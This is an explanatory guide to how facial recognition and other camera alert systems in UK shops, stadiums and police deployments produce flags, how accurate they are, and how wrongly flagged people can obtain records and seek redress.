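# Contesting automated flags from cameras in shops, stadiums, airports and streets

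## How a camera flag is made and where it can go wrong

A camera flag, or alert, is a message from a camera system to staff or police that a person or object in view needs attention. Shops, police forces, airports and stadiums use these systems to find people on a list, detect weapons or pick out behaviour that looks suspicious. The best-known kind is live facial recognition, which compares the face of everyone who passes a camera in real time with a watchlist, a stored set of faces that each have a reason for being listed. Staff or officers often act on an alert within seconds, and some of the people they act against have done nothing wrong.

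On 7 November 2026, a member of staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Bromley, south London, ordered Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher, to leave. Several security guards walked her out without giving a reason, and she heard that she was "banned for life". Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that she later found out the alert was for somebody else and an employee had confused the two of them. Facewatch, which supplies the supermarket's facial recognition, maintains that its software picked out the right person and that the human check failed.

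### From image to action

The system behind the Bromley alert is convenient to follow from start to finish because its vendor, Facewatch, describes most of the steps in a public privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*.

A flag starts with a CCTV camera filming everyone who enters the shop. Software then finds the part of each frame that contains a face and cuts it out, a step called face detection. This step doesn't identify anyone. The later steps are less reliable if the face is in shadow or half turned away, or if the picture on the watchlist is old or blurred.

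Next the software turns the cut-out into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Engineers train a neural network on many photographs to produce lists that are closer together for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. In its notice on live facial recognition, Surrey Police classes the template as biometric data, which brings a legal duty of extra care. Facewatch sends encrypted images to a cloud server and creates its templates there.

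The software compares the template of the person at the door with each template on the watchlist and computes a similarity score for each pair, which rises as the two templates get closer. It raises an alert if the highest score reaches a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers who resemble them.

Facewatch runs a second algorithm as a cross-check and sends an alert only if there is "at least a 99% similarity" or one of its own analysts considers the faces a match. The 99% is a score on the software's own scale, not the chance that the alert is right. That chance also depends on how many strangers pass the camera and how many faces are on the list. Facewatch obscures this difference by describing the number that shop staff see beside the picture as a "percentage of certainty". A guard who takes that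 phrase literally has little reason to check the match.

Under the rule just described, a high-scoring alert could go out before any Facewatch analyst had looked at it. But the company states elsewhere in the notice that a trained employee checks all alerts. Anyone disputing an alert has good reason to ask whether anyone checked it before it went out.

The alert reaches a device in the shop and shows the face from the camera, pictures of the listed person, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence. An employee then checks the alert before anyone acts on it, a step called human review. The employee, who can see the customer in person, either clicks "no match" or follows the shop's own procedure, which can range from doing nothing to intervening.

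This check also matters legally. UK law sets stricter conditions for decisions that a machine makes alone, and Facewatch says a person's rights over automated decisions do not arise here because humans are meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, accepts that these conditions don't apply to systems that only support a human decision. But under the ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, the human input must be active and must meaningfully influence the outcome. A guard who simply obeys the screen therefore weakens the operator's legal position. Oleh Sinkevych, whom staff at another Sainsbury's branch had wrongly asked to leave two weeks before Indge, complained that the software led them to "switch off their own judgement", a tendency researchers call automation bias.

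### One face or many, now or later

A passport gate also uses facial recognition, but it makes a one-to-one comparison. The traveller in effect claims to be a particular person by presenting a document, and the software compares the live face with the picture in it. If the software wrongly rejects a genuine traveller, an officer can check the passport. A shop or street camera makes a one-to-many comparison, or search. The person on camera has not claimed to be anyone, carries nothing that the system takes into account, and may not know that a search is taking place.

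Searching a watchlist also raises the chance of error, because the software compares each face with every face on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores two strangers above the threshold once in a million comparisons. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the probability of at least one false alert for a passer-by who isn't on the list is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. A shopping centre with 20,000 visitors a day would then produce roughly 200 false alerts daily. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but with real faces they are not. Somebody who closely resembles a listed person will set off the same alert repeatedly, while most people will never set off any.

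A single picture on the list can do a lot of damage this way. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, staff of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid uploaded one image in the Bronx in May 2020. Over the following months, that image produced more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all the alerts in the chain's system. The Los Angeles area accounted for 99% of the image's alerts, and four of them placed the same person in New York and California stores within 24 hours. Neither a shopper in Los Angeles nor the guard who followed her could have discovered this pattern without the whole log.

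The timing of a search also matters. In a live search the software compares faces as people walk by, and the confrontation follows at once. In a later search, which police call retrospective, an investigator takes a still from stored footage, say of a burglary, and runs it against a collection of images. This leaves time to check the result, but the person identified may first learn of it when officers come to arrest them. Police forces are also trying a hybrid called operator-initiated facial recognition, in which officers stop suspects in the street to check them against a watchlist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* argues that the type of search affects how far it intrudes on a person's rights, and calls for a complete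 ban on live searches.

### Flags that involve no identity

Weapon detectors look for an object, whoever is carrying it. Some are video software trained on pictures of guns. The software marks any region of a frame that scores above a threshold as a possible weapon, and a person usually checks it before anyone calls the police. Other detectors stand at entrances and are not strictly cameras. Visitors walk between two posts that generate a magnetic field, software compares any disturbance in the field with the kind that weapons cause, and a guard sees a picture of the visitor with a box over the suspect area. A laptop or an umbrella can set off these entrance detectors. A search normally shows what the object was, so any remaining dispute tends to be about how staff or police behaved in the meantime.

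Body scanners, which most people encounter at airports, bounce weak radio waves off the body and through clothing. The software marks places where the reflection differs from what its designers expect of a body, and shows them on a generic outline so that an officer knows where to search. A mark means only that the reflection differed, not that the software recognised a weapon. A prosthesis, a medical device or thick braided hair can cause one, so some travellers set off the scanner on every trip for reasons unrelated to any error in their records.

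Behaviour software tracks the position of a person's body and limbs from frame to frame and compares the sequence with patterns from its training, such as slipping goods into a coat, lingering by a shelf or climbing a barrier. Disputes over these alerts are usually about what a movement meant. The footage may clearly show a hand going into a pocket but not whether it held a lipstick or a phone. An alert can also lead to identity flags. If the software misreads a gesture and the shop acts on the alert by uploading the customer's face to a watchlist, other places that use the list may then flag the customer too.

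### Who is involved, and who holds which record

The operator is the shop, airport, stadium or police force that uses the system on the spot. The vendor supplies the system or runs its watchlist. Facewatch, a vendor to shops, is also a data controller in its own right, so it is legally answerable for the data it handles. Shops upload suspects with a witness statement, Facewatch reviews each incident, and the resulting list is shared. In a letter closing an investigation of the company, the ICO (2023) called the shared national watchlist a key element of the service, since it lets one business receive alerts about people whom another has uploaded. A shop can open only the incidents it uploaded itself, so a manager who turns a customer away may be unable to look up why she is on the list.

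Police either respond to a shop's call or operate their own systems with their own watchlists. The College of Policing is the professional body for policing in England and Wales. Its guidance, *Watchlist* (2022), advises forces to load a watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment, so that it is current, and to review each time whether every image should still be on it.

Regulators do not hold alerts, but they set rules, take complaints and sometimes investigate. The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) says the bar for lawful facial recognition in public places is high, partly because of the risk of identifying the wrong person. But the ICO's 2023 letter says Facewatch breached several basic provisions, including lawfulness and fairness, and then concludes that no regulatory action was required, given the changes the company was making and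 what it had told the ICO. Big Brother Watch (2026) complains that the ICO has been slow to intervene against private operators.

It helps anyone who wants to challenge an alert to know where the evidence is kept and for how long. Facewatch gives these retention periods.

| Record | Holder | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Face images of everyone who enters | Facewatch | Up to 7 days |
| Template of a person who matches nobody | Facewatch | Facewatch deletes it instantly |
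| The alert on the shop's screen | Shop | Disappears at once on "no match", within an hour if staff ignore it |
| The alert in the vendor's files | Facewatch | 7 days, though the notice also gives 48 hours for alerts about listed people |
| Watchlist entry and the reason for it | Facewatch | Up to 12 months after the last incident, two years where it involved weapons, or assault causing bodily harm, or a threat of either |
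| Ordinary CCTV, incident log, guards' notes | Shop | The shop decides |

Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise to Indge. On these figures, Facewatch would have deleted the alert by then unless it had kept it for possible legal proceedings, as it reserves the right to do. Other vendors have different retention rules. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that under the privacy policy for one US grocery chain's system, the biometric data of shoppers who don't match anyone never leaves the camera, while images and general footage are kept for 30 days.

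In the UK, the main way to get such records is a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about the requester. According to the ICO's *How do we consider rights requests for biometric data?*, an organisation that compares faces with a watchlist must be open about this in its answer, unless an exemption applies. The right also covers police forces. Greater Manchester Police list it in their facial recognition notice, along with the rights to have data corrected or erased.

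### Four ways to be wrongly flagged

A false match occurs when the software mistakes one person for another who is on the watchlist. For example, a nurse enters a chemist's and sets off an alert because she resembles a shoplifter from another town. To contest the alert, she needs the pair of images, the score and the threshold, and ideally the log of other alerts from the same watchlist entry. An apology from the shop won't prevent another alert, because her face will produce a similar score next week. The vendor has to replace or remove the watchlist picture, or block that particular pairing, though blocking may mean keeping some record of her, which she has good reason not to want.

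In a wrong approach, staff confront someone other than the person in the alert, as when the screen shows a man in a green jacket and the guard stops a different man in a green jacket at the till. Wrong approaches happened to Indge and to Warren Rajah, whom staff at a third branch confused with a listed offender, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*. The best evidence is the alert image alongside the shop's footage of the confrontation, with the times of both. The vendor may have no entry for the person, in which case a search of its watchlist will find nothing, and that result is easily mistaken for a denial that anything happened. A poster in the shop window directed Indge to Facewatch's website, but the remedy lay mostly with Sainsbury's, which had to lift the ban and deal with how its staff check alerts.

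A wrong watchlist entry is in one respect harder on the victim than a wrong match, because accurate software makes it worse. The match is right, but the person should not have been on the list. For example, a manager might upload a customer for stealing a drill she had paid for, and a month later a camera across town correctly recognises her. Something similar happened to Danielle Horan, whom two Home Bargains shops turned away after a false accusation of stealing about £10 worth of goods, Asian Trader reports. The useful evidence in such a case is the receipt, the bank record, the original footage and the accuser's statement, not the match score or threshold. In *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, the ICO asks small retailers to document their decisions and set time limits on alerts, and a shop that has done so will at least have a record to re-examine. The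 remedy is to delete the entry wherever it has spread. Facewatch removes an incident after a finding of no crime or a not-guilty verdict, but it lists people on reasonable suspicion. Many shop accusations never reach the police or a court, so the customer will often have to challenge the grounds for suspicion.

A flag can lead to a wrong consequence even when the match and the watchlist entry are both correct. For example, a police camera might correctly identify a missing sixteen-year-old, but officers handcuff her as though she were wanted. This can happen because police watchlists can include missing people and, in exceptional cases, victims and witnesses. The College of Policing suggests partitioning the list so that officers can tell these groups apart when an alert comes in. The evidence for this kind of complaint is the category under which the person was listed, the policy on how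 to respond, and video or witness accounts of what officers did. Deleting data would not help the girl in this example, who needs an acknowledgement, perhaps compensation, and a change in how officers respond to such alerts.

One failure can also cause another. A guard who stops the wrong man and then uploads his picture adds him to the watchlist by mistake.

### Recourse and contestability

Recourse means the reasons, correction, apology, compensation or change of practice that a flagged person can actually obtain. A legal right to correction is little use to someone who cannot find out which company holds the record. A system is contestable if the people it affects can dispute an output and have it reviewed and corrected. This requires, among other things, that the alert still exists when they ask about it.

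Redress for the customer and review of the alert often happen separately. Sainsbury's offered Indge an apology and a £150 voucher, which a shop can do without anyone reviewing the alert. A vendor can also review a disputed match promptly and correct its records in full, while the customer still gets nothing for having been marched out of a shop in front of her neighbours.

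## How likely an alert is to be wrong, and how much a human check helps

A guard who gets an alert needs to know how likely it is that the customer is the person on the watchlist. Vendors and police forces usually instead publish how rarely their software flags someone who isn't on the list. A system can correctly ignore 99.98% of passers-by who aren't on the list and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

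### Precision depends on the crowd

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Let N be the number of people who pass the camera and p the share of them who are on the watchlist. Let h be the hit rate, the share of listed passers-by whom the software recognises, and f the false positive identification rate, the share of unlisted passers-by who trigger an alert anyway. The software then raises N × p × h correct alerts and N × (1 − p) × f wrong ones, so

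precision = (N × p × h) / (N × p × h + N × (1 − p) × f)

The number of people scanned, N, is in every term and cancels out. A busier entrance produces more correct and false alerts, but any single alert is as likely to be correct as before.

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, the hit rate is 90% and the false positive identification rate is 0.02%, which is close to what UK laboratory tests of live systems have found. If one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist, the software correctly flags 90 of the 100 listed people and wrongly flags about 20 others. Precision is 90 out of 110, or 82%. If only one passer-by in 100,000 is on the watchlist, the same software with the same settings produces an expected 0.9 correct alerts and still about 20 wrong ones, so precision drops to about 4%.

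Dividing the hit rate by the false positive rate shows roughly how rare listed people can be before most alerts are wrong. Here the ratio is 4,500, so about half of the alerts are right if one passer-by in 4,500 is on the list, and most are wrong if listed people are rarer than that. An operator can't observe p, the share of passers-by on the list, because it doesn't know which listed people the camera missed, but it can estimate p from its confirmed alerts and the number of faces it scanned.

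Some places really do have almost no listed people walking past. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on scanning more than 500,000 faces. They got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Measured per face, that is an error rate of at most 0.0002%, which sounds superb. (Arrests are not the same as correct alerts, since police can recognise a listed person and have no reason to arrest them, so precision in the trial may have been above zero.)

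### Longer lists produce more false alerts

The false positive identification rate rises with the number of faces on the list. Testers use the rule that, while the rate is small, ten times as many faces give about ten times as many false alerts and barely change the hit rate. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, applies this rule in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It estimated that the Corsight software would give one false alert per 57,000 unlisted passers-by with 1,800 faces on the list, and one per 5,700 with 18,000. The hit rate was 89% in both cases.

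The effect on precision depends on who the additional people are. If ten listed people walk through a town centre among 100,000 others, the police can expect about nine correct alerts and two wrong ones with the shorter list. If they then add 16,200 people who live at the other end of the country and will never walk past, the number of correct alerts stays the same, but the wrong ones rise to between 17 and 18, and precision falls from about 84% to 34%.

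Metropolitan Police watchlists hold between 10,000 and 17,000 names, according to Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues. They cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that positive identifications averaged only 0.06% of the watchlist's size, or six people for a list of 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to a retail vendor that pools suspects from thousands of shops. A shopper flagged in one town has good reason to ask how many of the pooled faces that shop's camera searches.

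### Facewatch's 99.98%

Facewatch (2023) gave its accuracy in live conditions as 99.87%. The figure is now 99.98%, which Sainsbury's repeated when it apologised to a customer whom staff had wrongly approached (Retail Gazette, *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*, 2026). This accuracy figure is different from the company's 99% similarity score.

Facewatch's 99.98% figure most naturally means that 99.98% of the alerts it sends show the right person. In the most specific wording, in SecurityBrief UK, Facewatch describes "operational accuracy" after two algorithms and a human verification stage, and before an alert goes to the retailer. Facewatch sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, up from 252,943 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. If 0.02% of those were wrong, about 100 people that year, or roughly two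 a week, set off an alert because they looked like somebody else.

If the figure is a share of all the faces scanned, far more of the alerts are wrong. If the cameras scanned 500 million visits a year, to pick a number, a 0.02% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong alerts, about a fifth of all alerts. The company probably doesn't mean this, but police forces and their suppliers do quote accuracy per face, so it is worth asking the company in writing which it means.

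Even on the more favourable reading, the percentage only measures accuracy up to when Facewatch sends the alert. It can't include cases where staff then approach the wrong person, and it counts a correct match to a wrong watchlist entry as a success.

Facewatch first judges whether an alert is right, and then the shop's staff do. If staff follow the wrong customer and she leaves without complaining, nobody is likely to record the error. Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands* reports that one of the big four supermarkets has tested the system and that some observers worry about the lack of an independent audit.

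In May 2026 Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, apologised for three cases that The Guardian had reported and called them extremely rare beside more than 500,000 alerts a year. But he put all three down to human error in the shops, so they are not among the hundred or so false matches that the 99.98% implies, and dividing three by 500,000 doesn't give a useful error rate. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch had been in contact with 21 people over the previous year whom shops had wrongly flagged, according to its *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). That figure can't give an error rate either, because it counts only people who realised what had happened and found a campaign group to tell. The real number is presumably higher, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

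### Laboratory tests of live systems

Better evidence exists for the software that police use in the street. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC system of the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police for the NPL. About 400 people, mostly extras from acting agencies plus some police cadets, walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge at every pass. The laboratory later replayed the footage against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert on a volunteer had to be an error. In a separate run, it added the volunteers' own pictures and counted the correct matches.

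| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives with 178,000 faces listed | Estimate for 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Adjusting the face-detection settings raised the hit rate at the default threshold of 0.60 to 89% and the estimated false positive rate to 0.017%, or one in 6,000. An older version of the same software, tested with 2,000 to 4,000 faces on the list, had found 72% of listed people and wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000. Allowing for list size, false alerts fell roughly twentyfold.

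These estimates rest on few errors. The one-in-6,000 figure comes from 12 false alerts among about 4,000 walks, and seven people caused all 12. At 0.62 there were two false alerts, both from the same person. In another part of the study, the laboratory searched still pictures of the volunteers, and one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers. The laboratory could not find out why. Someone with a face like that may set off alerts wherever the system is running, so an average rate may understate their risk.

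Error rates also differed between ethnic groups, by an amount that depended on the threshold. At 0.56 the software wrongly flagged 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White volunteers, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%. For a list of 10,000 faces resembling the Met's arrest records, Mansfield estimated one false alert per 920 Black women who walk past and one per 5,800 White men. At 0.60, with the adjusted settings, it wrongly flagged four Asian volunteers, three Black volunteers and no White ones. The laboratory did not find that difference statistically significant and considered the system equitable at 0.60 and above, the setting it recommended.

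"Not statistically significant" is a weaker finding than "equal". With only seven people in the count, the test could easily miss a real difference, and Oswald and colleagues point out that differences too small for significance can still cause unfairness in practice. (They add that nobody challenged the laboratory's method in a recent High Court case about the Met's policy.)

The 2026 test of Corsight's software reused the same volunteers and footage and showed a similar pattern. At a threshold of 55 (Corsight's scale differs from NEC's), the three people who set off false alerts were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. At 50, with 18,000 faces on the list, the differences between groups became statistically significant. The College of Policing suggests that forces keep false alerts below one per 1,000 passers-by, but the rate for the worst-affected group was higher, and the laboratory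 classed the system as not equitable at that setting.

No law sets the threshold. South Wales Police usually set it at 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. In the same article, Lindsey Chiswick of the Met suggests that police might lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. That may well be sensible, but most of the extra false alerts would be for Black and Asian passers-by.

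The tests probably overstate the hit rate, because the laboratory took high-quality photographs of its volunteers within a day or two of filming them, whereas a custody picture may be years old. These police figures are not a reliable guide for shops, which may use different software and watchlists made of stills from their own CCTV.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs broader tests that compare face recognition algorithms. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that false positives in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. In one-to-many searches of US police photographs, African American women had the highest false positive rates, although some algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups. Chiswick considers NIST's work helpful but limited, since it does not cover operational scenarios.

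### The police tool for stored images

Later in 2025, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published results that sound far worse, but they concern a different product with a different use. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm, which police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. Each search returns a list of custody photographs similar to the submitted picture. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not among the roughly 180,000 photographs in the test. These are the shares of searches that wrongly returned somebody at a threshold of 0.8.

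| Person in the submitted picture | Searches with a false result |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false result, but the hit rate fell from 99% to about 92%.

If the software returns the wrong photograph, the person in it may become a suspect even if they were nowhere near the camera. Most wrong results show someone from the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million images, about a hundred times as many as in the test. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each possible match, and police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Biometric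 Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025) reports that the laboratory's test of it found no false positives and no missed matches for any group across a range of thresholds.

News coverage has confused live facial recognition with searches of stored pictures. Retail Gazette, in its story about Facewatch, reported that the Home Office has acknowledged that facial recognition "cameras" misidentify Black and Asian people more often. But the Home Office's December 2025 finding is about searches of stored pictures with Cognitec's software. If a shopper cites the 9.9% figure against a supermarket, the supermarket can easily reply that the figure is for a different system. The fairer argument is that live systems have also shown unequal errors at low thresholds, so the shop should disclose its threshold and any test of its own software by ethnic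 group.

### What police have counted in the street

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts. The force made 962 arrests after its deployments, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers let four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass without a stop and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The commissioner later gave a figure of 12 false alerts from more than three million faces for "last year" in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

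The Met's preferred rate, 0.0003%, is ten false alerts divided by the three million people who passed its cameras. This follows the definition in the College of Policing's *Terminology*, and any rate calculated this way will be tiny. Biometric Update's *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* likewise reports an accuracy of 99.9997% for Essex Police and its supplier after one false match. The Met also does well on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which is a more demanding measure. Even if the only correct alerts were one for each of its 962 arrests, precision would be 99%.

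That is about one-fiftieth of the laboratory's rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces. A threshold above 0.60 could explain much of the gap, since the laboratory recorded no false alerts at 0.64. Some of it may come from how errors are counted, because police can't confirm a false alert if the person disappears into the crowd before officers reach them.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the Met's response that the sample is very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. If 40% of them were Black and false alerts fell on people at random, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 80 times. If half were Black, it would be about once in 18. So the Met's statement holds if its crowds were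 around half Black, or if it tested something else, such as whether the errors match the ethnic make-up of the watchlist. A list on which Black people are over-represented will produce more false matches with Black passers-by even if the software treats every pair of faces alike, though that does little to justify the errors to the people stopped.

### How well people check a match

Operators usually respond that a human checks every alert. In psychologists' tests, people are poor at matching strangers' faces.

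In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues used a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and the most similar faces that the algorithm had found in a large passport database, and decided whether the same person was among them. They got more than half of the adult cases wrong and more than 60% of those involving children. Passport officers who worked with the system every day did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. A guard has an easier task in some ways, because he has one candidate instead of a list and can see the living person. But he faces the same basic difficulty, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most alike.

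The second difficulty is automation bias. In three experiments published in 2018, Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann asked people to compare pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different" on screen. Most of the labels were correct, but people were less accurate when a label was wrong.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some first saw a decision that supposedly came from a computer, some saw one that supposedly came from a person, and some saw none. Seeing a decision moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source the volunteers believed it had. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, but the decision changed how much similarity they required before accepting a match. If this carries over to shops, telling guards to look more carefully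 will not help much, because they are already looking. Withholding the software's verdict until they have made their own would help more, but a Facewatch alert shows them a "percentage of certainty" before they decide.

Volunteers in an experiment don't face the pressures of catching a thief or serving a queue, so field evidence matters too. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's early trials and published their report in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible. Officers accepted the other 26, lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejections were right, the reviewers caught 16 of 30 known errors, a little over half. The software is much better now, so reviewers have fewer mistakes to spot, but those are probably harder.

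Facewatch plans to alert police directly about the most serious offenders, and Fisher puts the average delivery time for alerts at four seconds, down from nine in January, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. If the human check happens within those four seconds, the analyst can only glance at the match.

Suppose a fairly good reviewer checks the alerts in the earlier example and rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

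| Passers-by on the list | Software alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 right, 20 wrong: 82% | 85.5 right, 6 wrong: 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 right, 20 wrong: 4% | 0.86 right, 6 wrong: about 12% |

Review spares 14 innocent people in either crowd, which makes it worthwhile. But where listed people are rare, about seven in eight of the alerts that pass review are still wrong, and the guard who acts on them now believes that somebody has checked. If the reviewer caught only half of the errors, as in the 2019 trials, about 8% of the alerts that passed review in that crowd would be correct.

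The table also leaves out wrong approaches like Monia Indge's, which no check of the match itself can prevent.

### Which numbers to ask for

Someone who disputes a false match should ask for the threshold in force at the time, the name and version of the software, and the size of the watchlist that the camera searched. The software must be named because vendors use different scales, so 0.6 on NEC's, 55 on Corsight's and 0.8 on Cognitec's are not comparable. With these details, the person can use an independent test of the same software to estimate the false positive rate, at least roughly. A reply that quotes only "99.98% accuracy" is not enough for that estimate.

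The other useful figures are that site's counts, over a month or more, of faces scanned, alerts raised, alerts that staff rejected, and alerts that proved wrong after somebody had acted on them. Police forces should have most of these, because the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* lists minimum figures for them to collect on deployments, and anyone can request a force's totals under freedom of information law. That law does not cover private shops. A subject access request won't produce the totals either, because they are not the requester's personal data, so a customer has to ask for them in the complaint and note any refusal.

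The number of rejected alerts is the figure to examine most closely. A shop with 2,000 visitors a day, a list of 10,000 faces and software as good as NEC's at its default setting should get a false alert about every three days, or around ten a month. If the manager says staff rejected no alerts all year, either the threshold is much stricter than the default or staff accept whatever appears on the screen.

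## Clearing one's name with a shop

Shoppers who are wrongly turned away usually have to work out for themselves what went wrong. Staff rarely explain, the shop and the vendor hold different records, and Facewatch deletes most alerts after a week. Under British law, shoppers can collect facts in the shop, then request the records, demand a correction, complain formally, go to the regulator and, as a last resort, sue.

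### In the shop

In January 2026, staff at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, told Warren Rajah to leave and would only point him to a poster about facial recognition. He asked afterwards, "What rights do I have?", according to Pavlyuk's BBC report, *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*. He had few rights at the door, because a shop is private property and a manager can ask a customer to leave without proving anything, unless the reason is discriminatory, such as race or disability. Guards have no general power to search a bag without consent, and they can detain someone only under the narrow rules on citizen's arrest. Arguing rarely helps, and the time is better spent collecting facts.

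The most useful question for a shopper to ask is whether she is on the list herself or staff have taken her for someone else on it. It also helps to ask what she is accused of doing and on what date. A Budgens shop accused one woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before and told her to leave, although she and her husband had not been there for months, according to TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*. Knowing the date lets a shopper look for a bank statement or work rota that shows she was elsewhere.

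She should also ask which company's system the shop uses, because it may not scan faces live. Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reports that Tesco is adopting after-the-event face searches across 3,000 stores, along with a crime-reporting platform called Auror. A request to Facewatch about an incident at a Tesco store would find nothing.

It helps to write down the time to the minute, the names on staff badges and the exact words staff used, and to photograph the poster, which normally names the vendor. Receipts and loyalty cards also help. When managers at the East Dulwich Sainsbury's stopped Matt Arnold in August 2026, he had already scanned his shopping and his Nectar card. The card links him to a specific till and minute, and may also show what he paid for on earlier visits.

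### Requesting the records

The next step is to send separate subject access requests to the shop and the vendor. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* has templates for both and advises attaching photos of an identity document and one's face, since the companies will otherwise ask for them, delaying the reply. The companies must reply within a month, though the law allows two more months for complicated requests.

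A month is much longer than the seven days for which Facewatch keeps an alert, and a request for a copy doesn't clearly oblige a company to suspend its routine deletions. But Facewatch's privacy notice allows it to keep data that is reasonably likely to be needed in legal proceedings. The request should therefore go out the same day and mention a possible claim. Something like this would do:

> This is a subject access request. At 1.40 pm on 12 March, staff at your High Street shop told me to leave because of a facial recognition alert. Please send me every alert, image, watchlist entry, incident report, witness statement and note you hold about me, with the similarity score, the threshold and a list of everyone who received the information. I am considering a legal claim, so please keep the alert, the footage of me from that day and any footage of the earlier incident. Please delete my identity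 documents once you have checked them.

People are understandably annoyed when asked for identification. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that he was not on its database. Facewatch replied that the law requires identity checks before it can disclose sensitive information. The requirement is reasonable, because without it anybody could find out whether a neighbour is a suspected thief, and Facewatch needs a photograph to search for people whose names it doesn't know. Facewatch says it deletes the documents after the check. Even so, Rajah had to hand over more personal data than most people on the list gave, because a member of staff had confused him with a listed man who was in the shop at the same time.

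Facewatch also told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in the approach, though the confrontation began with its alert. If Facewatch finds no entry for a shopper, she was not on the list, so either the software wrongly matched her to someone who was, or staff approached the wrong person. After the first week, Facewatch will have deleted the alert that would show whose face the software picked out, so the shopper can't tell from its reply which happened. It is then worth asking the shop directly whose face was in the alert.

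In February 2026, Home Bargains staff in Chester ordered Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, to abandon his shopping and leave because the cameras had flagged him for theft. When he called the number on the shop's Facewatch poster, he got only a recorded message asking him to email instead, as SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) recounts. The software had recognised him correctly, but his access request revealed that somebody had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

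Statements to the press are less informative than either reply. According to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch said of Arnold's case that "a correct alert was sent to the retailer", which then mishandled it. This most naturally means that the alert concerned another man, but an alert could also be called "correct" if the software recognised a customer whom the shop had listed by mistake. A shopper given such an answer should ask whether there has ever been an entry about them.

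A full reply should include the picture on the list and the template made from it. Nobody can read a template, so the ICO lets an organisation explain what a template is instead of deciphering it. The organisation can also withhold other people's personal data, so a shop may black out the name of the employee who made the accusation. The person flagged still needs the accusation, with its date and place.

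### How an entry is made and shared

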